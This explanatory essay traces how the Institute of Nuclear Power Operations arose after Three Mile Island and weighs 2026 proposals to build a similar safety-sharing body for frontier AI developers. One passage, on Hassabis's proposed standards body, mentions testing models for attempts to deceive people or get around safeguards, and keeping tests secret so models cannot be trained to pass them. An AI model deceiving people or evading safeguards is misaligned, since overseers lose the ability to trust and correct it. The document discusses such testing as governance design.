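# The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a model for sharing safety lessons between AI developers

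## Three Mile Island and the founding of the institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private nonprofit in Atlanta, Georgia. The companies that run America's nuclear power plants set it up in 1979 and still pay for it. INPO inspects its members' plants with help from other members' staff, accredits the training of plant personnel, and tells every member about failures and mistakes at any one of them. It does most of this in confidence. It has no legal powers; those belong to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants. In 2026 several writers proposed INPO as a model for companies that develop artificial intelligence.

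The nuclear power industry founded INPO after the accident at Three Mile Island. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had described the accident's central mistake in writing more than a year before it happened.

### The accident

Three Mile Island Unit 2 stood on a river island near Middletown, Pennsylvania. It had a pressurised-water reactor, in which water carries heat away from the uranium core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top, kept that pressure steady. A relief valve above the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

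At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Within seconds, pressure in the reactor rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape through it. A light on the control panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, and the panel did not directly show the valve's position.

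Two minutes later the emergency pumps started by themselves and forced water into the reactor, which is called high-pressure injection. If the crew had left them running, the core would very probably have stayed under water. The reactor held too little water, but as the pressure fell, water around the core boiled and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its gauge showed the level climbing. The crew concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut the pumps back. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure.

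For more than two hours nobody in the control room realised that the plant was losing its coolant. By the time someone closed the block valve, a second valve on the same pipe, the top of the core was dry. About half of the core melted. Little radioactive material escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

NRC investigators later concluded that the accident would not have happened if the crew had followed the written procedure for a loss of coolant. This is probably correct, but it explains little, because the crew did not know they were losing coolant and the plant's procedures were inconsistent on the point. The regulator had not examined the valves closely either. Its rules counted neither the relief valve nor the block valve as "safety-related", because each had the other as a backup.

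### The warning from Davis-Besse

Much the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 the relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressuriser rose, and the crew shut off high-pressure injection while the reactor was still losing water. The consequences were minor because the reactor was new and running at about 9 per cent of full power, so the core gave off little heat, and because after some twenty minutes the crew worked out what was wrong and closed the block valve.

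Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who studied the event, worried more about the crew than the valve. Trained operators had switched off the emergency cooling during the kind of accident it was designed for. On 1 November 1977 he wrote a memo titled "Customer Guidance on High Pressure Injection Operation", proposing that the company tell its customers when they could safely stop the pumps. James Walters, who worked in the part of the company that dealt with customers, replied on 10 November that he thought the crew had acted correctly given their training, and that he feared longer pumping would fill the whole system with water.

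Bert Dunn, who ran the group that analysed emergency cooling, took the matter up next. On 9 February 1978 he wrote to Jim Taylor, the manager of licensing, that at full power the same event could well have uncovered the core. He called it "a very serious matter" and asked for prompt correction. He also drafted a rule. A crew could stop high-pressure injection in only two situations:

- the separate low-pressure pumps had been delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, steadily, for ten minutes; or
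- the reactor's pressure had returned to its normal value, about 2,200 pounds per square inch, and its temperature was no higher than normal.

A week later, after colleagues in field service had commented, Dunn sent Taylor a revised version that crews would find easier to apply.

Such a rule is useful because operators can apply it from instrument readings. A crew that had it on 28 March 1979 would have needed only to see that neither condition held and leave the pumps alone. They could have done this without knowing that a valve was open or that they were in a loss-of-coolant accident.

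The rule never reached them because the company's customer-service side still had the doubt that Walters had raised. On 3 August 1978 one of its managers, Donald Hallman, wrote to Bruce Karrasch, whose department was responsible for how the plant's systems worked together, to ask whether continued pumping would fill the system and damage it. Hallman's department would not send the new instructions until someone answered. By 28 March 1979 Karrasch's department had not settled the question, and Babcock & Wilcox had told its customers nothing.

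Nobody along this chain suppressed the warning, and Hallman's question was a fair one for an engineer to ask. But no one had a deadline for answering it, and no one outside the company knew it was unanswered, so leaving it unanswered had the same effect as rejecting the warning.

The warning could also have reached other plants through the government, but that route failed too. The NRC published a description of the Davis-Besse event, but listed it under "valve malfunction" and didn't mention that the crew had interrupted the emergency cooling. Readers at other plants would have learned about the stuck valve but not the crew's action, which was more useful to know. An NRC inspector did recognize the problem with the crew's action. He raised it inside the agency for about five months in 1978 without result, then bypassed his superiors and went to two of the commissioners. They met him a week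 before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Part of the trouble was that the NRC gathered a great deal of information on how plants were running but had no systematic way to search it for danger signs. Operators (the companies that run the plants) and manufacturers also had a financial reason not to look too closely at their own mishaps, because a report could lead to stricter rules, and nobody could tell in advance which company would have to pay to meet them.

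In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, one person in the nuclear industry recalls working out from a television report that the relief valve had stuck open, and then feeling "disbelief that TMI did not know what had happened at Davis Besse".

### What the Kemeny Commission asked of the industry

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed an inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, reported in October 1979. It wanted stricter regulation but did not think regulation would be enough, since a plant can meet every government requirement and still be unsafe. The commission therefore said that the industry had to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

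Two of the commission's requests describe most of what INPO later became. The commission asked for a programme of safety standards covering management and operating practice as well as equipment, with independent evaluations to check whether plants met them. It also asked for the systematic collection and analysis of operating experience from all nuclear plants, and for an international network to send the results quickly to those who needed them. Where experience showed that a design or operating practice should change, the commission wanted realistic deadlines for the change.

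The Kemeny Commission made a less famous recommendation that reads almost like a commentary on the Babcock & Wilcox memos. It asked managers at both operators and suppliers to insist on early diagnosis of safety questions, set deadlines, penalise those who missed them, and make sure the findings reached the people who had to act on them. It also asked each operator to create a separate safety group reporting to senior management, and asked the state agencies that set electricity prices to consider whether their decisions discouraged spending on safety.

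### Who founded INPO, and how fast

In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO says the Kemeny commission "helped to influence" the decision to create the institute. Summaries of this history often go further and present INPO as the industry's answer to the commission's report. The dates support INPO's weaker claim, because the commission's report already refers to the "recently created" institute.

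The operators had begun to organise in April 1979, within weeks of the accident. The National Academies recorded that the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association, led them to form an oversight committee of eight senior executives to direct the industry's response. Floyd Lewis, the head of Middle South Utilities, chaired it. By early September the new institute had a steering committee led by William "Bill" Lee of Duke Power. At that time Robert Loftness (1979), head of the Washington office of the industry's research institute, sent the NRC's chairman a draft paper on the plan.

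In the weeks before 6 September, the institute was still only a plan, with no site, director or board (NRC, 1979). Its organisers hoped to open by January 1980 with about 200 employees, and thought they had to persuade some 250 chief executives. They also had insurance in mind as an inducement. A committee of financial specialists was working on a mutual scheme to cover the extraordinary costs of a future accident, and expected to require companies joining the scheme to participate in INPO.

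Mike Wallace, a former senior executive at the operator Constellation Energy, writes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011) that the whole process took less than six months. That figure fits the time it took to decide to create the institute better than the time it took to get it working. On 11 March 1980, nearly a year after the accident, Lee and INPO's first president reported to the NRC's commissioners. The transcript, *Progress, Status and Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (NRC, 1980), records that INPO then had 36 staff, eleven of them on loan from operators. It had formed two of the six evaluation teams it wanted, and its first inspections were only pilots.

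Lee candidly told the commissioners that the industry was doing this because many in it had realized, by April and May of 1979, that they had been treating compliance with regulation as if it were safety. They had also realized how much they depended on one another. He said he had never seen the country's private, public and cooperative power companies work together so enthusiastically, and that they were contributing "with money and with people". Their funding for 1980 came to $11 million.

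INPO's founders considered 107 candidates for president and chose Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine. They also gave the institute an advisory council of outsiders. The early members Lee listed for the NRC included a former director of safety at NASA, a biochemist from Harlem Hospital, a Texan who sat on the boards of several environmental organisations, and two former members of the Kemeny Commission.

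### The institute today

INPO had 22 members at the start of 2025, including every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. That count may already be out of date, because Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* announced a new member. INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, nearly all of it from members' dues, which rise with the number of sites and reactors a member runs.

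INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and staff on loan from the industry bring the total to roughly 375. A loan normally lasts 18 to 24 months. Operators also lend people for much shorter stints, and INPO expected about 650 of them in 2025. Wilkinson argued for the longer loans in 1980, saying that an engineer who has spent a year or two looking into other companies' plants is more valuable to his employer when he returns.

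INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of member companies, so the institute judges the plants of the people who oversee it. INPO acknowledges in the NRC volume that this arrangement is unusual, because the industry oversees INPO while giving it "ample authority" over the industry. At least two directors must have recent experience directly supervising a nuclear station. The outside advisory council still exists, with 10 to 15 members from education, science, business and finance, but it can only advise. One can reasonably doubt whether INPO can be strict with the companies that fund it, and its structure alone does not settle the question.

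Wallace lists INPO's four original programmes as evaluations, training, analysis and assistance, and the same four still account for most of its work. In a plant evaluation, or peer review, a team that includes staff from other operators inspects each plant about every two years and reports to its chief executive. In event analysis, INPO studies what went wrong at individual plants and sends the lessons to all the others in confidential event reports.

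The plainest weakness that Three Mile Island exposed was in training, since the crew did roughly what their instructors had taught them. INPO now runs the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which an operator joins once all its operating plants have accreditation for every training programme that requires it. INPO and the industry jointly write the criteria, and INPO's staff examine each programme against them. A separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, whose participants include former NRC executives, then decides whether to grant, renew, defer or withdraw accreditation, or to put the programme on probation. Every programme must seek renewal every six years. The NRC has had its own regulation on the training of plant personnel since 1993, and it accepts that the board upholds standards that meet it. NRC staff may watch the board's sessions and, on request, join the teams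 that visit plants.

The fourth kind of work is assistance. A plant that has trouble with part of its maintenance, for example, can ask for help, and INPO will send a team that includes someone from another plant that does that job well. Weaker plants get priority. INPO also organises help across the industry when a type of equipment starts to fail. Serious failures in main generators, which turn a plant's steam power into electricity, doubled between 1999 and 2003, so in 2004 the industry began a programme of visits by specialists. INPO suspended the visits once performance had improved, then resumed monitoring generators in 2016 when new faults appeared.

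The NRC sets legally binding requirements, inspects plants for compliance and can penalise an operator that falls short. INPO judges plants against standards that the industry helps to write and that often go beyond the law, and its authority over an operator depends on the consent of the other operators.

INPO and the NRC have a written agreement that lets the NRC use some of INPO's data and, if the operator agrees, observe some of INPO's inspections. When INPO finds something that an operator must by law report, it tells the operator's managers and leaves the report to them. If the operator has broken federal rules and does not report it, INPO's policy is to make sure the NRC finds out.

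In 1978 the warning about emergency cooling had to pass between a few departments of one manufacturer and then reach that manufacturer's customers, who had good reason to want it. Frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general AI models, would have to pass such a warning to their direct competitors. When people at one of these companies see a system fail in a way that other companies' systems might, how could they warn the others in time?

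## The proposals to copy the institute for AI

In September 2026 David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at the University of California San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times that America's large AI developers should build their own version of INPO. In October Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, made a similar case in the Live Science article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Both start from the idea of shared fate, that one company's accident damages every company in the industry. They disagree about how much the companies can achieve without government backing.

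### Victor's consortium

Victor thinks INPO succeeded because it separated two jobs that people lump together as "regulation". One is learning what the new risks are and how to avoid the worst of them. The other is setting binding rules and penalizing companies that break them. INPO does the first and leaves the second to the NRC. Victor says the heads of AI companies have something like INPO in mind when they call for regulation, but other companies and apparently the Trump administration resist both kinds because they fear the punitive one so much. He believes self-regulation will fail if any big company stays out, so a body that only helps its members learn has the advantage of being easier to join.

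In practice, learning and punishment are not entirely separate for INPO's members. INPO does not fine them, but a bad inspection can still cost them money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that an operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders), and that INPO's inspections affect the premium.

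Victor's consortium would begin with as few companies as possible, the large ones working in the United States, and expand later. Experts would review one another's companies. He doubts that developers would lend it their best people, as nuclear operators do to INPO, because they would fear losing both staff and trade secrets. He would instead hire engineers who worry about keeping AI under control and pay them enough to stay. The consortium would then lose the advantage that Wilkinson, INPO's first president, saw in long loans, which is that inspectors take their knowledge back to their companies.

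He acknowledges the weakest point in his plan, which is that the usual motives for self-regulation are not strong at present. In industries that regulate themselves, he writes, companies act because they fear a disaster and because they know the government may impose something more onerous. He thinks the American government has largely lost the ability to intervene credibly, and he doubts that any AI incident so far has been frightening enough to inspire a serious effort. He argues that waiting will make things harder, because more companies in more countries will reach the frontier. This is a good reason to want the consortium soon, but it would do little to persuade a reluctant company to join.

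Victor discloses that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board, though he is not an employee. So he knows the institute first-hand and may be inclined to favor it. He claims that it made nuclear power safer and improved the industry's economic performance, but gives no figures.

### Bhardwaj's private coordination with the state behind it

Bhardwaj calls the leading AI companies "hostages of one another", which echoes the title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. He wants them to evaluate each other's models before release, share safety information through secure channels, agree on red lines around certain capabilities, and submit to independent auditors. He is encouraged that Elon Musk has suggested peer review of advanced models before release.

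INPO does something like the first two of these. Red lines and outside auditors go further, which makes it a more pressing concern that companies might, as Bhardwaj concedes, talk about safety in order to slow their rivals, keep out newcomers or put off binding rules. Red lines invite more suspicion of a cartel than a notice warning other companies about a failure because, unlike such a notice, an agreement not to build a certain capability directly restricts competition.

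He answers that private coordination works only inside a system of public authority. Governments should require companies to report incidents, insist on independent evaluation, and hold legal powers in reserve. If Victor is right about the American government, the United States lacks such a system.

The history of nuclear power supports Bhardwaj here. Throughout INPO's life, the NRC has had the power to revoke an operator's licence, and Trout cites scholars who argue that the constant threat of stricter regulation keeps the industry policing itself. We therefore cannot tell from INPO's record whether a consortium would work without a credible government behind it. Victor may still be right that companies should try this, but the nuclear industry never had to.

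### Earlier comparisons with nuclear power

Trout had made the case for an AI counterpart to INPO in December 2025, in more detail than either newspaper-length article. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, though he says it did not pay for the research. He identifies two problems that developers cannot solve on their own.

The first is free-riding. A company that skimps on safety keeps all the money it saves, while its competitors bear much of the loss if an accident ruins the industry's reputation. Their shared fate therefore gives each company a reason to police the others, but also a temptation to leave the work to them.

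The second, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, would arise even if every developer cared only about the public good. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Sharing information before anyone acts would reduce that chance, so developers have a reason to cooperate even if they do not fear for their profits.

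Trout sees the beginnings of a solution in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, but says it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. To speed up the change, he proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer would become the industry's self-regulator. Membership would no longer be voluntary, and the government's approval would protect the companies from antitrust suits over their cooperation on safety.

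This would deal with reluctant companies, which Victor's plan allows to stay out, but it would require the kind of government action that Victor does not expect. Trout also admits that the operators of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance in 1979, from a conventional insurer. He takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than conventional insurers, but it could also mean that insurance does little by itself.

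Until recently, people who compared AI with nuclear technology mostly discussed institutions other than INPO. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and never mentions INPO. She cites ten works that discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI. The IAEA checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. She also describes researchers who treat the NRC as a possible model for domestic oversight.

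Some of the 43 works may still mention INPO. Hatz's example search terms include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", which are more likely to find writing about weapons and treaties than about how companies run power stations. She also calls work on domestic safety regulation a relatively new category. Still, the imbalance makes sense, because authors who compared AI with the atomic bomb wanted to know how states could restrain each other, and INPO's example doesn't help answer that question.

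A common objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and Bhardwaj himself notes that a nuclear facility is harder to hide than a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This is a serious problem for an inspectorate that has to catch governments cheating, but less so for INPO, because its members let inspectors in and want at least some of their findings.

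A few authors had looked to the nuclear industry for ways of learning from accidents. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers share information about incidents and suggested drawing lessons from the nuclear and cybersecurity industries, where such sharing was more mature. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, used the NRC as an example. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed at least two of its staff at every plant, and it can investigate the causes of a major incident. Ortega proposed a government agency with similar access to AI companies and the power to make them change their safety measures. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, drew on nuclear liability law and suggested that a federal body certify how developers manage risk. All three proposals are meant to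 help companies learn from failure, but the two from 2025 rely on the state to make this happen.

### Hassabis's standards body and the other alternatives

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street and licenses people who work there, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA.

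Hassabis's body would classify any model that scored above a threshold on certain benchmarks as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. It would initially design the tests in consultation with developers, but later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the procedure had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

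Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed the idea within about a week, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

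Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a licensing agency might develop in stages. Developers would first notify the government of their largest training runs, then submit risk assessments for them, and eventually need approval before starting them. Regulators could inspect data centres and would decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release. An international agency would monitor these national systems. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips, and Belfield relies on this threat to persuade governments to take part.

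| Model | Who inspects | Who sees the results | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO's staff, with staff from other operators | The operator's chief executive; all members receive the lessons of significant events, in confidence | INPO has no legal powers; other operators apply pressure, the insurer can raise premiums, and the NRC can act separately |
| Licensing agency, such as the NRC or Belfield's national regulator | Government inspectors or approved outside evaluators | The agency, which may publish them | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing permission |
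| International inspectorate, such as the IAEA or Belfield's international agency | International inspectors | The agency and its member governments | Member governments, for example by withholding chips |
| Hassabis's standards body | Its own testers, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body and the agencies it works with; Hassabis does not discuss publication | Nobody at first; later a model that failed could not enter the American market |

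Hassabis's proposal looks closest to INPO, since industry would pay for the new body too. But that body would mainly examine a product at one moment, while INPO examines how a company works, year after year. A test of the Three Mile Island reactor before it opened would probably not have revealed that its crew had learned the wrong rule about emergency cooling. Kierans and colleagues also warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. A review 30 days before release would come after much of that use.

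Hassabis also does not say how one developer would learn what had gone wrong at another. Developers would work with the body on critical weaknesses found after release, and the body might choose to warn the other developers, but he does not make this part of its job. INPO was created largely to give such warnings. The two proposals could coexist, just as American nuclear plants have both a licensing agency and INPO.

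### The argument in six premises

Victor and Bhardwaj both wrote short opinion articles, and neither sets out the full argument for copying INPO. It seems to need six premises:

1. An accident at one AI developer would harm all of them, so each has a reason to care how safely its rivals work.
2. When something goes wrong at one developer, the others can learn something useful from it.
3. People from rival companies are able to judge whether a developer works safely.
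4. Developers will be more candid about their failures if what they reveal stays confidential.
5. The members can make a company that lags behind improve.
6. This arrangement made nuclear plants safer.

If these premises are true, AI developers have good reason to expect that an institute like INPO would make them safer. Victor relies most openly on the first, third and sixth. Neither he nor Bhardwaj argues for the fourth, although INPO does most of its work confidentially and Bhardwaj asks for transparency. The premises support different parts of the institute, so if one is false, that would not necessarily defeat the whole plan.

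If the first premise is false, developers have no selfish motive to share safety lessons. A company might even gain customers when a rival has an accident, and then it would have no commercial reason to warn the rival beforehand. The lessons would be just as useful, but a government would probably have to compel companies to share them.

Even if the first premise is true, it does not guarantee restraint. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises an economic model of two companies racing to develop a technology, in which a single disaster would permanently reduce both companies' profits to zero. Developing the technology creates this risk, which grows as they advance. When each company can monitor the other precisely enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium (every outcome in which neither gains by changing its plan alone). But each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the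 other had. So even when a disaster would hurt both companies equally, they need some way to see what their rivals are doing.

The second premise holds only if developers suffer similar failures and a remedy found at one company also works at others. Jeff Place of INPO says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO's event reports include recommendations for other plants to act on. Bert Dunn's 1978 rule about emergency cooling would have been useful at Three Mile Island because the plant's reactor came from the same manufacturer as Davis-Besse's. If each AI developer's systems fail in their own way, or only the developer's own tools can fix them, other developers will learn little they can use from its event reports.

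Peer inspections depend on the third premise, that rivals have the necessary knowledge and can be trusted with what they see. If it is false, somebody else has to inspect. Victor warns that review by people who do not know what to look for "can be worse than nothing", since a company that has passed a bad inspection may believe it is safe. Companies could still share event reports without peer inspectors if they were willing to describe their own failures honestly.

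Confidentiality keeps customers, regulators and the public from learning things they might want to know. The fourth premise justifies withholding that information. If companies would be just as candid in public, or would hide their worst failures even in private, then secrecy mainly protects the companies, and they might as well publish their reports.

If the fifth premise is false, the institute will help companies that already want to improve and leave the worst as they were. INPO can work only with operators that belong to it. When it finds a large enough gap at a plant, Place says, it documents the gap and its causes and works with the plant to close it. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several new nuclear companies have balked at joining. The fifth premise matters more if the first is true and one accident can ruin everybody, because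 careful developers could then be ruined by a careless one they cannot influence.

The sixth premise, that INPO made plants safer, is the evidence that the other five can work together. If it is false, because plants would have improved anyway or because the NRC deserves the credit, the other five could still be true of AI. Developers might still reasonably set up an institute, but the approach would be unproven. If INPO did make plants safer, it did so in an industry with a regulator that could shut a plant down and an insurer that required membership, so the result may not apply to AI developers who have neither.

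## Whether one company's accident harms them all

A company shares another's fate if it would lose money from the other's accident despite having done nothing wrong itself. The loss is net of anything the company would gain from the accident, such as customers who switch to it. Shared fate is therefore a matter of degree, and there is none if the gains outweigh the losses.

Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear operators policed one another through INPO because another accident anywhere could close every plant. He wrote that they had united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling quoted that phrase in 2011, when it was considering whether oil companies should set up their own version of INPO. It also quoted Rees's description of the industry before Three Mile Island,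 when each operator behaved like an "island unto itself". An accident at one plant could have hurt the others then too, but operators acted on that danger only after an accident had happened. Any reluctance among AI developers to cooperate today therefore does not show that an accident at one company would leave the others unharmed.

According to Stoneturn's report on worker safety in the nuclear industry, Rees noticed a second motive, which was that operators wanted to escape stricter regulation by the NRC. This is also a form of shared fate, because a new rule binds careful and careless operators alike.

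### What the accident cost other operators

American support for nuclear power fell from a record 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, Bhardwaj writes in Live Science. He doesn't name the pollster, and some of the fall may have come before the accident. Still, a loss of support for nuclear power in general hurts every company that sells it.

Regulators also added rules and enforced them more strictly after 1979, until a Republican Congress targeted these measures in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Operators were especially vulnerable to tighter regulation because they spend so much on a reactor before it generates any electricity. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, point out that anyone who can delay construction or operation, such as a regulator or a local opponent, therefore has considerable power over the industry.

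Cancelled reactors are harder to interpret. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* examines 251 American reactors, almost all that companies ever planned, and about two dozen variables that might explain why companies finished some and abandoned others. The variables include safety rules and fines, but also a reactor's size, its builder and the rate of inflation. A company that cancelled a reactor in 1980 may have done so because of Three Mile Island or because the reactor had become too expensive, and counting cancellations doesn't distinguish between these reasons. They also overlap, since stricter rules could make a reactor more expensive.

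The accident did not close every plant. In 2011 the United States still had 104 reactors at 66 sites. The outcome Rees's operators feared came closer to happening in Germany, where companies lost their plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Camacho writes that Fukushima spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power and halted a revival that many people had expected in the United States. The German operators had no part in the accident and could have done little to prevent it.

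Companies usually try to distance themselves from an accident elsewhere. Blandford and May list the standard replies: we don't build our reactors that way, we don't operate them that way, and we understand the physics. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, Western operators could fairly give the first reply, because the Soviet reactor had design faults that theirs did not. But such a reply protects a company only if voters and governments accept it, and in Germany after Fukushima they did not.

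### How far operators competed

When INPO began, most of its members had little to lose by helping one another. An American electricity company was traditionally a regulated monopoly, as NRC's *Effects Of Electric Utility Market Deregulation* explains. It had an exclusive right to supply its area, and in return government commissions controlled its prices. Duke Power could lend an engineer to a plant in Ohio without any risk of losing its North Carolina customers to the plant's owner.

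Operators also had few technical secrets to protect, since they ran a small number of well-known reactor designs. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling thought INPO would be harder to copy in the oil industry, where companies compete partly through technology. Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, warned that companies might resist inspections that could reveal confidential information to competitors.

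The head of ExxonMobil, Rex Tillerson, nevertheless told the commission that "Safety is not proprietary". Four of the five largest oil companies had already acted together in July 2010, soon after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, when they committed $1 billion to a joint company that would contain blown-out wells. Many smaller producers worried about the cost and about getting access to the equipment, and were more drawn to a cheaper scheme run by a contractor. An accident can therefore bring strong competitors together, but sharing equipment for the next disaster is easier than telling a competitor about one's own mistakes.

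In the 1990s, regulators began opening electricity markets to competition, which might have made nuclear operators more secretive. In *Enhancing Performance in a Time of Change*, NRC chair Jackson (1996) told the chief executives at INPO's annual conference that deregulation and competition were among the challenges then facing both INPO and the NRC.

The NRC's paper on deregulation warned that some companies might struggle to pay for operating their plants safely and dismantling them after closure. Its *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997) expressed a broader concern about public health and safety. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the OECD's nuclear agency found that nearly all operators felt pressure to cut costs and produce more electricity.

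Competition also gave small operators a reason to work together. Nuclear Engineering International reported that some plants formed alliances to share services and save money, while others hired large nuclear companies to help with management. An NRC chairman said ownership was starting to consolidate among fewer operating companies. A company that owns several plants gains directly by passing a lesson from one to another.

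These accounts describe worries and reorganisation but do not measure whether operators became less candid. INPO kept its members, but that does not show they stayed candid, because they needed membership for their insurance and could withhold information without resigning.

Even in an open market, nuclear operators compete only mildly. Electricity from one plant is the same as electricity from another, so a company that learns to run its reactor more safely does not offer a better product. Many plants also never entered a competitive market. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists Millstone in Connecticut as selling its power competitively, but lists Palo Verde in Arizona and Diablo Canyon in California under the older kind of regulation, in which prices are based on costs. The experience of the 1990s is therefore some evidence about sharing under moderate competition, but much weaker evidence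 about sharing between companies that compete for the same customers with rapidly changing products.

### When it pays to share a lesson

Suppose a company has learned something from a failure and is deciding whether to warn a rival. If it cares only about profit, it should do so when

*d* × *L* > *C*

Here *d* is how much the warning would reduce the chance of an accident at the rival, *L* is the company's own net loss if that accident happened, and *C* is the competitive and practical cost of giving the warning. If the rival would ignore the warning, *d* is zero.

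The figures below are illustrative. They are not estimates for any real company.

| | Utility in 1980 | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of a rival's accident (*d*) | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Damage to the company from that accident | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Gain from customers who switch to it | $0 | $500 million |
| Net loss (*L*) | $2 billion | $500 million |
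| Expected benefit of warning the rival (*d* × *L*) | $2 million | $5 million |
| Cost of warning the rival (*C*) | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Does it pay to share? | Yes | No |

In this example, the AI developer's warning would prevent more accidents than the utility's and has a larger expected benefit, but the developer still stays silent. Competition discourages sharing both by making a warning more costly to give and by reducing what a developer loses when a rival has an accident. A utility with a local monopoly could not take its neighbour's customers after an accident, so no gain offset the damage it suffered.

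The result depends on the numbers. If no customers switched, the AI developer's expected benefit would be $10 million, equal to the cost. If removing the commercially valuable details from the warning cut the cost to $2 million, the developer would gain by sending it. It might, for example, describe what its AI agent did and how to detect the same behaviour, but leave out how it had trained the agent.

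Warning four rivals like the one in the table would raise the expected benefit to about $20 million, but it would probably raise the cost too, because all four could use the information.

If a company gained more from customers leaving a rival after an accident than it lost from the damage, it would have no financial reason to warn the rival, even if the warning cost nothing. The economic model of a race that Clark summarised leaves out this possibility, because in it a disaster ruins both companies.

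A company may also report its own failures so that it can learn from other companies' failures. The inequality includes only the benefit of making a rival safer. If an institute required members to report their failures in order to read everyone else's, a company that stayed silent would lose useful warnings. The value of those warnings should be added to the left-hand side, and for a company with much to learn, it could be the largest part.

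The inequality also leaves out the public. When an accident kills people or damages property, the companies may pay far less than the full cost. Some of what a company loses by helping a rival is also the rival's gain, so it is not a loss to society. Companies following their own interests will therefore share less than the public would want, even when they judge the odds correctly.

### The nuclear start-ups outside INPO

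Participation in INPO shows how new nuclear companies view the risk that one company's accident will harm them all. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Suppliers design and build reactors, and their programme is separate from operators' membership, but many of the new companies intend to run their reactors themselves.

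Camacho asked all the companies in the pilot programme about their plans. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

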